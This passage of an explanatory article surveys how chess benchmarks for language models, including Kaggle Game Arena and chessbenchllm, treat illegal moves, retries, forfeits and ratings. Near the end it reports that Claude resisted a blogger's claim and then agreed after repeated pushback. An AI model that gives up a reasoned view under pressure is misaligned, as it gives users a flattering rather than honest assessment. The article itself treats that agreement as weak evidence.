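# How game benchmarks for language models handle illegal moves

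## What a game benchmark does when a model plays an illegal move

A game benchmark measures a language model by having it play games, against other models or against an ordinary game program, and ranking it by the results. Chess is a common choice, and others include poker and the party game Werewolf. Games are attractive as benchmarks because their rules determine who wins, so nobody has to grade the model's answers, and because the opposition gets harder as models improve. A language model produces text, which a program called the harness turns into a move in the game. The harness writes the prompt, reads the reply, checks whether the move is legal, and determines what happens next.

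Models sometimes reply with an illegal move. A benchmark needs a rule, written in advance, for handling these moves, and the rules vary widely. The same illegal move can lose the model the game in one benchmark and have almost no effect in another. A model's win rate therefore depends on both how well it plays and how the benchmark treats illegal moves, and the win rate alone says little about whether the model knows the rules.

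### One turn, from prompt to verdict

Kaggle Game Arena is a platform on which language models play each other, and Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, print its chess prompt in full. At every turn the harness sends the position, the moves so far and the model's colour. It asks for the strongest move, adds that the move must be legal, and requires the reply to end with the words "Final Answer" and the move. One sample prompt gives a model playing Black this position:

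`8/8/8/1p3r2/8/5k1K/8/8 b - - 7 54`

This is Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), which writes a chess position as a line of text. Slashes separate the eight ranks, which are listed starting from Black's side of the board. Digits give the number of empty squares, lowercase letters stand for black pieces and capitals for white ones. So Black has a pawn on b5, a rook on f5 and a king on f3, and White has only a king, on h3. The remaining fields show that it is Black's turn, that neither side can castle or capture en passant, that there have been seven moves since the last capture or pawn move, counting each player's moves separately, and that the game has reached move 54.

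The history follows in Portable Game Notation (PGN), the usual plain-text record of a game, here running from "1. e4 c5" to "54. Kh3". In principle the best move depends only on the position, but the designers included the history partly because some models of the time read FEN unreliably but coped well with a list of moves. A model that plays an illegal rook move may therefore know how a rook moves but be mistaken about which square it is on.

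Black can checkmate at once by moving the rook to h5. In standard algebraic notation (SAN), which players use and this harness requires, the move is Rh5#, where R is the rook, h5 is the square it moves to, and # means checkmate. In the notation of the Universal Chess Interface (UCI), a protocol from 2000 that connects chess engines to the programs that display the board, the same move is f5h5, the starting square followed by the end square. PGN, FEN and SAN all go back to the *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which readers of the newsgroup rec.games.chess wrote.

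SAN usually omits the starting square, so a reader needs the position to know which piece moves. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) chose UCI for this reason in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. In their example, White can play Bb5, or f1b5 in UCI, after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6. If a model has written only "B", it could mean either bishop, whereas "f1" identifies which one.

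Suppose the reply in the endgame ends with "Kg3". The harness can read this move, and g3 is only one square away, but Black's king would be in check there because it would stand next to White's. A player may not finish a move with their own king in check, so the move is readable but illegal. Players break the same rule when they fail to answer a check. Earlier in this game, Black's rook on h5 checked White's king on c5, and moving the king to b5 would have left it in check along the same rank.

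A reply is malformed if the harness can extract no move from it, even if the idea behind it is excellent. It might end with "the rook gives mate", for example, or break off before it reaches an answer. According to the *Core* page of its documentation, the chess library python-chess raises one error for text that is not a well-formed move, another for an illegal move, and a third for an ambiguous move, as when two rooks could both reach the named square. It also tolerates some common deviations in spelling. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise normalise small lapses such as a missing checkmate sign, so they would accept "Rh5" for "Rh5#". The number of errors a benchmark finds therefore depends partly on how forgiving its parser is.

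Many benchmarks count illegal moves and malformed replies together. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), which tests chess-trained language models on checkmate puzzles, measures how often a model outputs a valid move, which it calls sanity. A reply fails if it contains no readable move or an illegal one. A combined figure like this is easy to compute, but it does not show whether a model lost track of the board or ignored the answer format.

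Models make different kinds of illegal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues trained small language models on chess games alone and had them complete a move in 1,000 positions, given the square of the piece to be moved. They sorted the illegal completions by type of error. With 15,000 training games, their basic model made 168 moves of a kind that the piece cannot make, ran into a blocked path 48 times and left its own king in check 40 times. With 200,000 games, those counts fell to 1, 10 and 12. The models learned which piece stood on a square fairly easily, but blocked paths and checks, which depend on several pieces at once, took longer to learn. These models were tiny by current standards and the exact counts no longer matter much, but the distinction between types of error still does, and it is lost when a benchmark reports only the total number of illegal moves.

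### Why older game programs rarely had the problem

An ordinary chess engine generates the legal moves from the rules and searches only among those, so it never considers an illegal one. Programs trained by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) need an extra mechanism to handle illegal moves. Their neural networks typically have a fixed set of outputs, one for each action that could ever occur in the game, and most of those actions may be impossible at any given moment. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) cites a version of the video game Dota 2 with 1,837,080 such actions.

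The usual remedy is action masking. The game supplies a mask, a row of ones and zeros marking which actions are currently possible, and the program rules out the impossible ones before it chooses. The *Tutorial* for PettingZoo, a programming library for games with several players, builds a mask for a prisoner on a seven-by-seven grid. When the prisoner is in the top left corner, the entries for left and up are 0 and those for right and down are 1. In Huang and Ontañón's example, a network gives four actions the same score, so each has probability 0.25. If one action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, its probability drops to practically zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each.

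Masking works very well, but it doesn't teach the learner the rules. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to harvest resources in a small strategy game. For some agents, a mask blocked invalid choices of which units to select and target, while others only received a penalty for invalid actions. The masked agents reached a score of 40 on all four map sizes. Penalised agents could match that on the smallest map, but none averaged more than 1 on the larger ones. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the score on the largest map fell to about 17, and the agents selected an invalid unit roughly 150 times per episode, in episodes of at most 200 steps.

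*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) calls masking standard practice and explains this collapse. Training under a mask gives the network no signal for telling valid situations from invalid ones, so it depends on the mask for the rules. When the researchers also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, it learned enough of the rules to play from its own predictions, losing about 2% of its score.

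Software for programs that choose from a masked list of actions can end the game if an invalid action still gets through. PettingZoo's TerminateIllegalWrapper compares each action with the mask. At the first forbidden action, it ends the game for all players, gives the offender a reward the designer has set beforehand, normally a negative one, and gives the other players 0. Such programs should almost never trigger this safeguard.

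A language model writes its chess move as text, token by token, rather than choosing from a set of outputs with one for each move. A harness that calls the model through a company's public API generally receives only the finished reply, so it can check whether the move is legal but cannot mask illegal moves beforehand. The rule for handling illegal moves, which used to be a technical detail, therefore helps determine what the benchmark measures.

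### What a benchmark has to settle

A legal-move list, either in the prompt or available on request, is the closest thing to a mask. In the endgame above, Black has 15 legal moves, and a model given the list only has to copy one of them. It can still fail to do so, but a legal reply is then weak evidence that it knows how the pieces move. The list can also reveal more than which moves are legal. Full SAN marks checkmate with #, so one of the 15 entries would be Rh5#, and a model could find the winning move by looking for that symbol. Without a list, the model has to work out from the position which moves are legal, which is harder and gives the experimenter more information.

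After rejecting a move, a benchmark can give bare or diagnostic feedback. With bare feedback, the model is told only that the move was illegal. Diagnostic feedback includes a reason or repeats the position. If Black tries Kg3, for example, the feedback might include the fact that White's king guards g3. This can help a model that misread the board, but a legal move on the next attempt then shows less about what the model knew unaided, because the harness supplied the correction.

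The retry cap is the number of further attempts a model gets before a sanction, and how those attempts are counted matters as much as the number. With a cap of three per turn, a model could in theory have 162 replies rejected over 54 turns and still finish the game. With a cap of three per game, the fourth rejected reply brings the sanction, whenever it comes. A cap on consecutive failures usually works like a per-turn cap because a legal move resets the count, but the two can differ if the harness lets the game continue after a failed turn. Human tournaments also cap illegal moves, and their cap is strict.

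Benchmarks differ most in the penalty they impose. Under a forfeit, the model loses the game regardless of the position. A harness may instead substitute a move, either a random legal one or a harmless default; in Game Arena's poker, a second consecutive illegal action becomes a check or a fold. The game then continues, but some of the moves are no longer the model's. In the endgame above, a random move has one chance in 15 of delivering the checkmate that the model failed to name. Other benchmarks abort the game and either record it in a separate category or exclude it from the results. Exclusion biases the measure of the model's strength, because it drops exactly the games in which the model failed to produce a legal move.

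However a benchmark handles illegal moves, it can also log first-attempt legality, the share of turns on which the model's first reply is a legal move. Retries and substituted moves do not raise this number. If the prompt lists the legal moves, however, the number measures how often the model picks a move from the list, not how often it finds a legal move unaided.

### How results become ratings

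Most chess leaderboards report an Elo rating, or something built like one. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for human players. It places everyone on a single scale on which the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If A is rated R_A and B is rated R_B, the expected score for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect half a point each. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 to 76%. The Bradley–Terry model expresses the same idea without the logarithmic scale: each player has a positive strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). Setting p to 10^(R/400) turns one formula into the other.

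Benchmarks generally work backwards from the results to the ratings that fit them best. In the Bradley–Terry model, these are the ratings under which each player's expected total of points equals the total it scored. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues fit their chess ratings to all the match results at once, counting a draw as half a point, and set the lowest-rated model to 0. Only the differences between ratings on such a scale are meaningful, so a rating of 900 is not equivalent to a human player's rating of 900.

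The rating calculation uses only the points from each game. If the model playing Black in the endgame above answers Kg3 on all four permitted attempts, it scores 0 and White scores 1, even though White has only a king and could never have given checkmate. The calculation treats this result the same as a win on the board. A low rating can therefore mean that a model plays weakly, or that it plays decently but occasionally gives an illegal move and cannot correct it.

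Where an uncorrected illegal move forfeits the game, even a very low error rate per turn can lose it, because the risk recurs on every turn. The games that Toshniwal and colleagues used average about 75 moves, counting both sides, so each player has to find a legal move 37 or 38 times, and the sample game from Game Arena had already required more than 50.

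## Kaggle Game Arena chess: three retries with no explanation

In Kaggle Game Arena's chess benchmark, a model that gives an illegal move gets three more attempts at the same turn. If all four attempts fail, it loses the game. The prompt includes the position in FEN and the move history, but no list of legal moves.

### One line after each rejection

When the harness rejects a reply, it adds a single line to the prompt saying that the move was not legal and asking the model to try again. The line does not include the reason, the pieces that are pinned or attacked, or any alternative moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues withhold this information because they want the model to recover by its own reasoning. In all their prompts, they aim to describe the game fully, state the goal clearly and add as little else as possible, so that the results reflect the model's ability rather than the wording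 of the prompt.

Even a rejection with no explanation rules out one move. A model that is unsure which of several moves are legal can try them one after another until the harness accepts one. A legal move on the fourth attempt is therefore much weaker evidence that the model knows the rules than a legal move on the first.

In the documentation for their harness, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe three ways to ask again: repeat the prompt unchanged, add the line about the illegal move, or add that line and explain which rule the move broke. They recommend adding the line without the explanation. The harness also supports majority voting, which allows no retries. It asks the model the same question several times in parallel and takes the most frequent answer. If that move is illegal, the model fails the game at once.

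A malformed reply also triggers a retry with the same message. This can mislead a model that chose a good move but wrote it in the wrong format, since the message tells it to look for a different move. Kaggle's *Create an LLM Harness*, a guide for people who connect models to other games on the platform, recommends two separate messages. After an illegal move, the harness quotes the move back and asks for a legal one. After an unreadable reply, it shows the model the end of that reply and restates the required format. Kaggle reasons that a single message either leads the model to fix its format when the move was the problem, or gives it no help with the format.

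The guide's default is two attempts in total, compared with four in the chess setup, and nothing in it indicates that the chess leaderboard has adopted its settings. Like the chess designers, Kaggle advises against legal-move lists. Its reasons are that lists encourage a model to pick mechanically, and that in some games, such as checkers with its forced captures, finding the legal moves is part of the challenge.

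The chess harness is more lenient about notation. It accepts moves without a checkmate sign, and even ambiguous moves. According to the documentation by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the harness chooses at random between the possible moves when a reply is ambiguous, which spares the model a retry over a small slip. In the sample game from the previous section, Black's ninth move was Nbd7, where the b shows that the knight on b8 moves, since the knight on f6 could also have gone to d7. If the model had written only "Nd7", the harness would have moved the wrong knight half the time.

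Some harnesses parse replies too leniently. When they find no proper answer, they search the model's reasoning for any legal move, and they often pick one that the model had considered and rejected. Kaggle counted 7,477 such substitutions in the archive of one game, affecting 74% of the episodes. A harness like that would record very few malformed replies, but many of the moves would not be moves the model chose.

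### The ratings and the retries

For the technical report of September 2026, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had each pair of 11 models play 40 games, with each model playing White in 20. Each model played 400 games, and the total was 2,200. The researchers ran the models through five companies' public interfaces, with default settings and no tools. They estimated the intervals around the Bradley–Terry ratings by recalculating the ratings on many random resamples of the games.

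| Model | Rating | 95% interval | Retries per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1217–1428 | under 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 1205–1405 | – |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | about 0.5–1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | usually well below 1 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | about 0.5–1.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | about 0.5–1.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | 425–603 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 163–323 | – |
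| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 124–277 | – |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | 50–211 | over 5, often over 10 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | set to 0 | over 5, often over 10 |

A dash means the authors give no separate figure for that model in their text. The retry counts include malformed replies, and some are ranges because a model's average varies by opponent.

The large gaps in this ranking are reliable, but some of the small ones are not. Gemini 3 Pro's 316-point lead over o3 corresponds to an expected score of 86%. However, the two Gemini models swap places in Chess Opening, a variant in which each game starts from one of 20 popular openings, and the intervals of o3 and GPT-5.2 overlap.

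The main text describes the retry figures as averages per game, while the caption of the corresponding chart describes them as averages per turn. They must be per game, because a model gets at most three retries per turn and so could not reach the reported average of more than five.

The number of retries per game gives a rough estimate of first-attempt legality. If a model needs ten retries in a game of 40 turns and each falls on a different turn, its first reply failed on ten turns, so its first-attempt legality is 75%. If the retries are clustered as tightly as the rule allows, with three on each of three turns and one on a fourth, only four first replies failed, and the figure is 90%. For a model with fewer than 0.2 retries per game, the same calculation gives at least 99.5%. The best model therefore almost never needed retries, while the weakest models relied on them in every game.

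In games with many retries, only about 10 to 20% of the errors come in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues think that memorised openings are probably part of the reason. A model that has seen thousands of games with the same first ten moves can continue them without working out what is legal, but it cannot do this once the game reaches an unfamiliar position. One common error is ignoring a check, and responding to checks was also among the slower things for the small chess models of Toshniwal and colleagues to learn.

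The Chess Opening variant shows a similar pattern, but it is a weak test of the memorisation explanation because its games start after just one move by each side, in popular openings that a model may know equally well. Games that started from unusual positions would show more clearly how much models rely on memory to make legal moves early in the game.

### What the link between legality and strength can show

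The strongest model in the table needs the fewest retries, and the weakest ones need the most. The forfeit rule must cause some of this link, because a model that fails four times loses the game and its rating falls. But the link would probably exist without forfeits, because a model that loses track of the pieces will make blunders as well as illegal moves. Losing may also cause illegal moves, since a player under attack is in check more often, and check makes most moves illegal.

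Retries and rating are much less closely linked in the middle of the table. o3 is rated 76 points above GPT-5.2 but tends to need more retries. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning needs retries in the same range as o3 but is rated 377 points lower. Once a model makes only about one error per game and usually corrects it, the number of errors is a poor indicator of how well it plays.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that a model's retry count also varies considerably with the opponent and is closely related to the opponent's strength. A strong opponent may create harder positions, but it may also win sooner and leave less time for late errors. Counting retries per turn would remove the effect of game length, but not the effect of harder positions.

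Forfeits also distort the retry count, so a low count is a good sign only if the model also finishes its games. Suppose a model makes no errors until its eighth move, then fails all four attempts and forfeits. It records only three retries for the game, fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5 typically needs, even though it could not get past the opening.

The technical report does not give the number of forfeits, so a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek V3.2 lost most of its games by checkmate or by running out of attempts. Logs of every action are public, so anyone could count the forfeits and publish them beside the ratings.

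Some evidence suggests that the weak models also play badly when their moves are legal. The authors used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate each side's chance of winning throughout the games. The models are about level in the opening, but the chances of DeepSeek V3.2 and the Claude models fall steadily in the middlegame. These estimates depend on the position on the board, not on who later forfeits, so the low ratings are not purely a product of the rule. Without the forfeit counts, it is impossible to say how much the rule lowers them.

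### The August 2025 exhibition

The rule was first tested publicly in August 2025, when Kaggle launched Game Arena with a three-day knockout tournament. *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) reports that eight models took part, seeded by preliminary test matches. Each match consisted of four games. Jacobs reported in *Top AI models from OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to compete* that the models got no list of legal moves, had 60 minutes for each move, and could forfeit a game by persistently making illegal moves. The limit was four attempts in total, the same as in the later technical report.

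All four matches on the first day ended 4–0. The most lopsided was between OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. PedroPinhata (2025), in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*, reported that no game in that match lasted more than eight moves and that Kimi K2 forfeited all four. It played good moves while it could follow opening theory but failed soon afterward. In some games it knew where the pieces were but got their moves wrong, and in others it misread the position.

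Reminding a model how a bishop moves won't help if the model is wrong about which square the bishop is on. Under Game Arena's rule, both faults produced the same message after each attempt and the same result, so only Kimi K2's written comments made it possible to tell them apart.

The other matches had forfeits too. According to PedroPinhata, only the match in which Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude 4 Opus had more checkmates than forfeits. o4-mini checkmated DeepSeek R1 in two of their four games. If every game that day ended in checkmate or a forfeit, at least eight of the 16 were forfeits: four by Kimi K2, two by DeepSeek R1 and at least two by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which lost to Grok 4.

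The chess columnist McShane (2025) wrote in *LLM chess* that most games in the whole exhibition ended in checkmate. The two accounts are consistent if forfeits became rarer in the later rounds, as one would expect in a knockout, since the models that forfeited most were eliminated on the first day.

Models could still play badly in the later rounds. McShane prints a game from the final between o3 and Grok 4 in which o3 lost its queen on move 12. Grok 4 lost its own queen to a simple knight fork a few moves later, and o3 won the game. All the moves on the board were legal, but many club players would have avoided both blunders.

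o3 won the tournament with 4–0 in every round, as Chessdom reported in *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Four of its 12 wins were thus forfeits by Kimi K2 within eight moves, and these say almost nothing about how well o3 plays chess. The other semifinal was much closer. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro drew their match 2–2 before Grok 4 won the tiebreak, according to PedroPinhata (2025), in *Grok Defeats Gemini On Tiebreaks, Advances To Final Against o3*.

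The official ranking came from a separate leaderboard, not the exhibition. Google promised over a hundred games between every pair of models for this leaderboard in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced the platform. The first leaderboard had more than 40 games per pair, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025), and put o3 first with an estimated human rating of 1686, ahead of Grok 4 with 1395. The organisers said those games had no tools and "no move validation". Since the harness did check moves, this presumably means the models could not check a move before submitting it.

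The rule appears not to have changed since. The technical report gives the same four attempts and the same prompt, which has no list of legal moves. The competing models have changed. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess leaderboard, as Kelly reported in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026). The technical report appeared in September but ranks only models that were available in February.

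### Where the 78% figure comes from

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) states that illegal moves accounted for 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's recent chess competition. The paper uses this figure to show the need for its method, in which a model writes its own program for checking moves. The authors work at Google DeepMind, which built Game Arena's harness, so they may well have had access to the full results. But they cite only Game Arena's general web page for this figure, and they don't give the number of losses or the dates of the games.

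The 78% figure cannot come from the exhibition alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost four games there, and a share of four losses can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A share that rounds to 78% requires at least nine losses, in which case seven would be forfeits. The most likely source is the much larger set of games behind the 2025 leaderboard. The 2026 technical report cannot be the source because it does not include Gemini 2.5 Flash.

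The 78% is a share of losses, not of games or moves. A model that plays 100 games, loses nine and forfeits seven of those would have the same percentage as a model that loses 90 and forfeits 70. The share of moves that were illegal could be much lower, because four failed attempts on one turn are enough to lose a game. Some of these losses may also have come from malformed replies, which the harness treats in the same way as illegal moves.

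Lou and colleagues also write that these losses came from simple illegal moves and not from strategic blunders, but a model that forfeits may also have blundered earlier in the game. Weak models in the 2026 games made most of their errors in the second half, when their positions had usually already worsened. If the same was true of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it may already have been losing many of these games when it ran out of attempts. Evaluating the position at each forfeit with an engine would show whether the illegal moves turned an equal or winning position into a loss or only ended a hopeless game sooner.

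The figure also applies to one model from 2025. Its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, is second in the 2026 ranking, 28 points behind Gemini 3 Pro.

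## Chess leaderboards that allow one retry, as human tournaments do

In tournament chess, a player loses the game on their second illegal move, not their first. This rule is in the current Laws of Chess, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE, 2022) has applied since January 2023. At least one leaderboard for language models cites it as the basis for its own rule.

### What the Laws of Chess prescribe

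Under FIDE's *Article 7*, an illegal move is completed only once the player has pressed the clock. Until then, the player can put the piece back and choose another move. After a completed illegal move, the arbiter restores the position from before the move and gives the opponent two extra minutes, or one minute in rapid and blitz games. The player must then make a legal move, and the touch-move rule requires them to make it with the piece they touched if that piece has a legal move.

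Illegal moves are counted over the whole game, so a player who corrects one on move 10 and makes another on move 50 loses. The exception is when the opponent could not give checkmate by any series of legal moves, in which case the game is a draw. In the endgame from the first section, White had only a king, so if Black played Kg3 twice, a human arbiter would declare a draw rather than a loss as in Game Arena.

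FIDE also penalises some procedural faults as if they were illegal moves, such as pressing the clock without moving or castling with both hands. These faults are the closest human equivalent to a language model's malformed replies.

Until the end of 2017, a player lost a rapid or blitz game for a single illegal move if there were too few arbiters to supervise the games closely. FIDE Arbiters' Magazine's *Changes Regarding Rapid-Blitz Illegal Moves* (2018) explains that ending this rule brought fast chess closer to classical chess and removed an "unusually catastrophic" penalty for one mistake.

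### One illegal move per game

The chessbenchllm leaderboard, titled *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, borrows the one-retry rule from human tournaments. At each turn, its harness gives the model the position in FEN, a text drawing of the board, the moves so far, the opponent's last move and any reasoning the model produced earlier in the game. The model replies with a single move in UCI notation. After an illegal move, it receives a notice and one retry. A second illegal move forfeits the game.

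This description leaves unclear whether the count of illegal moves resets each turn. The reference to FIDE suggests that it does not, and the game records support that reading. Of 65 games forfeited between December 2025 and April 2026, 57 contain two illegal moves and eight contain three. Those eight were all between two language models, so the loser could have made two illegal moves and the winner one. The seven forfeits against ordinary chess programs, which never make illegal moves, each contain exactly two, even in a game that lasted 37 moves.

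The retry cap is almost certainly one per game, whereas Game Arena allows three retries on every turn. If the count reset each turn, some models would have corrected an early mistake and then failed twice on a later turn, giving totals of three or more even against a program.

The leaderboard copies only part of the human rule. It sets no time limit per move, so it cannot penalize a first illegal move by giving the opponent two extra minutes, and the model loses only its one retry. It also has no touch-move rule, so a model that attempts an illegal bishop move may retry with a king move. The published rule makes no exception for an opponent who cannot give checkmate.

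### Ratings on a human scale

Chessbenchllm uses Glicko-2, an extension of the Elo rating system by the statistician Mark Glickman. Each player has a rating, a rating deviation that measures how uncertain the rating is, and a volatility that measures how erratic the player's results are. The 95% interval is the rating plus or minus 1.96 deviations. New players start at 1500 with a large deviation, which shrinks as they play.

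The deviation also determines how much a result counts. Against an opponent whose rating is certain, the expected score follows the Elo formula from the first section. Against an uncertain opponent, Glicko-2 first multiplies the rating difference by

g = 1 / √(1 + 3φ²/π²)

where φ is the opponent's deviation divided by 173.7. For a deviation of 350, the usual starting value, g is about 0.67, so a lead of 300 points counts as a lead of 200. Claude Fable 5.2 at medium reasoning effort had played one game by mid-November 2026. Its rating was 1198, its deviation 348, and its interval ran from 515 to 1881, which is practically no information.

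The leaderboard ties its scale to human play by including opponents with fixed ratings. Two are versions of Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players at a particular level, with ratings of 1628 and 1816 from thousands of games on the chess site Lichess. A stronger engine, Eubos, is rated 2357. The weakest opponent, a program that plays random legal moves, is assigned a rating of 400 because Lichess ratings go no lower. Because that rating is a convention and no fixed opponent falls between it and the weaker Maia, a model's rating of 600 does not show that it plays like a person rated 600.

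A separate column gives the percentage of legal moves. The table shows a selection from mid-November, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets.

| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
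| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 1085 | 688–1482 | 22 | 100.0% |
| Random mover | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 378 | 258–498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (none) | 303 | 215–391 | 202 | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −500 | −588 to −412 | 369 | 53.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |

The leaderboard defines the last column as first-attempt legality, but judging by one game, the column appears to count every attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 without reasoning has played only once, as White against the random mover, and forfeited after 16 moves with two illegal attempts. Its listed score is 88.9%, which is 16 legal moves out of 18 attempts. First-attempt legality would be 94.1% (16 of 17 turns) if both illegal attempts came on the last turn, or 88.2% (15 of 17) if they came on different turns. The difference is negligible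 for the best models, but a model that plays two legal moves and then fails twice on its third turn would score 50% instead of 67%.

### What a rating below the random mover measures

The random mover has won 1,458 of its 2,003 games, and 70 of the 136 model entries rank below it. It gives checkmate only by accident, so nearly all of those wins must be forfeits. Its only chess skill is that it always plays legal moves, which is enough to beat a model that cannot get through a game without a second illegal move.

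Those second illegal moves often come early. Of the 65 forfeits, 55 came within the first 12 moves and 23 within the first two. These games were mostly between weak models, many running without a reasoning stage, so the proportions do not hold for the whole leaderboard. But they do show that the lowest ratings reflect early forfeits. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, repeatedly forfeited after two moves.

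The 42 lowest-ranked models have no draws in nearly 5,800 results, counting a game twice when two of these models met. Weak play that ran its full course would produce at least some stalemates and repetitions, so very few of these games can have lasted long enough to reach one.

A simple calculation shows what the rating means in this range. Suppose a model plays only the random mover, has no draws, and always wins unless it forfeits first. If it forfeits in a fraction f of its games, its score is 1 − f, and its rating settles at

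R = 400 + 400 × log₁₀((1 − f)/f)

A model that forfeits half its games is rated 400, one that forfeits 90% is rated 18, and one that forfeits 99% is rated −398. The formula does not include the quality of a model's moves. The leaderboard sets no minimum rating, to help distinguish weak models, but three models are rated exactly −500, which looks like a lower limit in practice.

Win percentages can mislead here too. Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning won 147 of its 202 games but is rated about 100 points below the random mover, presumably because most of its opponents forfeited before it did. If 95% of its moves are legal and its errors are independent, its second illegal move would come after 40 attempts on average. That is about the length of a full game, so it can outlast a weak model but would often forfeit before it could win by checkmate.

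Near the top of the leaderboard, the ratings mostly reflect how well the models play chess. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort makes about one illegal move in 500, so it will rarely make two in one game. How often a model makes illegal moves is a poor guide to its strength here, as in the middle of Game Arena's table. GPT-5 at medium effort made no illegal moves in 22 games but is rated more than 500 points below GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model that occasionally makes one.

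### ChessBench's coherence score

ChessBench, a different leaderboard with a confusingly similar name, combines two measures of legality into what it calls coherence. The formula and scores here come second-hand, from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's model Claude wrote. It defines coherence as

coherence = share of moves that are legal × share of games with no illegal move

In July 2026 the five highest scores were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.764 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.716 for o3.

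The second factor makes the score sensitive to how errors are spread across games. Suppose two models each play 100 games of 40 turns and make ten illegal moves, so that 99.75% of their moves are legal. If one model makes all ten in a single game, 99% of its games are clean and its coherence is 0.988. If the other makes one in each of ten games, 90% of its games are clean and its coherence is 0.898. The score therefore usefully distinguishes an agent that fails badly once from one that fails slightly all the time. But the product alone does not show which factor lowered it, so reporting the two shares separately is more informative.

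Coherence also magnifies small differences in legality. If errors are independent and a game has 40 turns, a model with legality m plays a fraction m⁴⁰ of its games without an illegal move, and its coherence is m⁴¹. By this formula, GPT-5.4's coherence of 0.915 corresponds to about 99.8% legal moves and o3's 0.716 to about 99.2%. Chessbenchllm lists almost the same figures, 99.7% for GPT-5.4 at high effort and 99.2% for o3. The figures differ more for GPT-5.5, whose coherence implies 99.7%, while chessbenchllm lists 96.8% to 98.0% depending on the reasoning setting. Different prompts could explain the gap.

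*ChessBench* concludes from GPT-5.4's score that the most coherent model forfeits at most 8.5% of its games. The 8.5% is a correct upper limit on games that contain an illegal move, because neither factor in the formula can exceed 1. But such a game ends in a forfeit only if the rules allow no correction.

### How far the comparison with human players goes

The summary also argues that language models' central weakness in chess, revealed by their illegal moves, is that they do not maintain an adequate picture of the board. It attributes their low ratings to this weakness. jonathan (2026), who published the summary on a blog, recounts in *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* that Claude first resisted the claim and then agreed after repeated pushback, so Claude's agreement is not independent support for it.

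The leaderboards' results only partly support the argument. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence on ChessBench but is rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, so something other than illegal moves is lowering its rating. Whether the best models are novices also depends heavily on the rating scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 1149 on ChessBench, but 2037 or 2178 on chessbenchllm, depending on its reasoning setting. The second leaderboard estimates that this is equivalent to a FIDE rating of roughly 1800 to 2050, the level of a strong club player.

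*ChessBench* also overstates human reliability when it states that nobody who has learned the rules makes such moves. FIDE would have had little reason to soften its penalty for rapid and blitz if competent players never incurred it. The more important difference between people and models is probably what happens after the mistake. A person who has overlooked a check can usually see it as soon as the arbiter points to the board, and the lost time is a reason to take more care, so a first illegal move is a poor predictor of a second. A model that has misread the position may well misread it again, because being told only that the move was illegal does not correct the misreading.

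Chessbenchllm supplies the current position at every turn, in two forms, so a model does not have to reconstruct the board from memory. Forgetting therefore cannot fully explain these errors. When Llama 3.3 70B fails on its third move, it has either misread the position in the prompt or failed to work out what the rules permit.

In tournament chess, a player who has to seal a move is in a situation that closely resembles a model's. When a game breaks off overnight, the player to move writes down the next move and seals it in an envelope, and nobody checks it until play resumes. Under the guidelines FIDE publishes alongside the Laws, a player who seals an illegal, ambiguous or unintelligible move normally loses the game, with no retry.

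## LLM Chess: a list of legal moves on request and a loss after three failed attempts

LLM Chess lets a model ask for a list of legal moves, whereas on Game Arena and chessbenchllm the model has to work them out itself. Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, started the benchmark in 2024, and Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues describe it in a December 2025 paper, *LLM Chess*.

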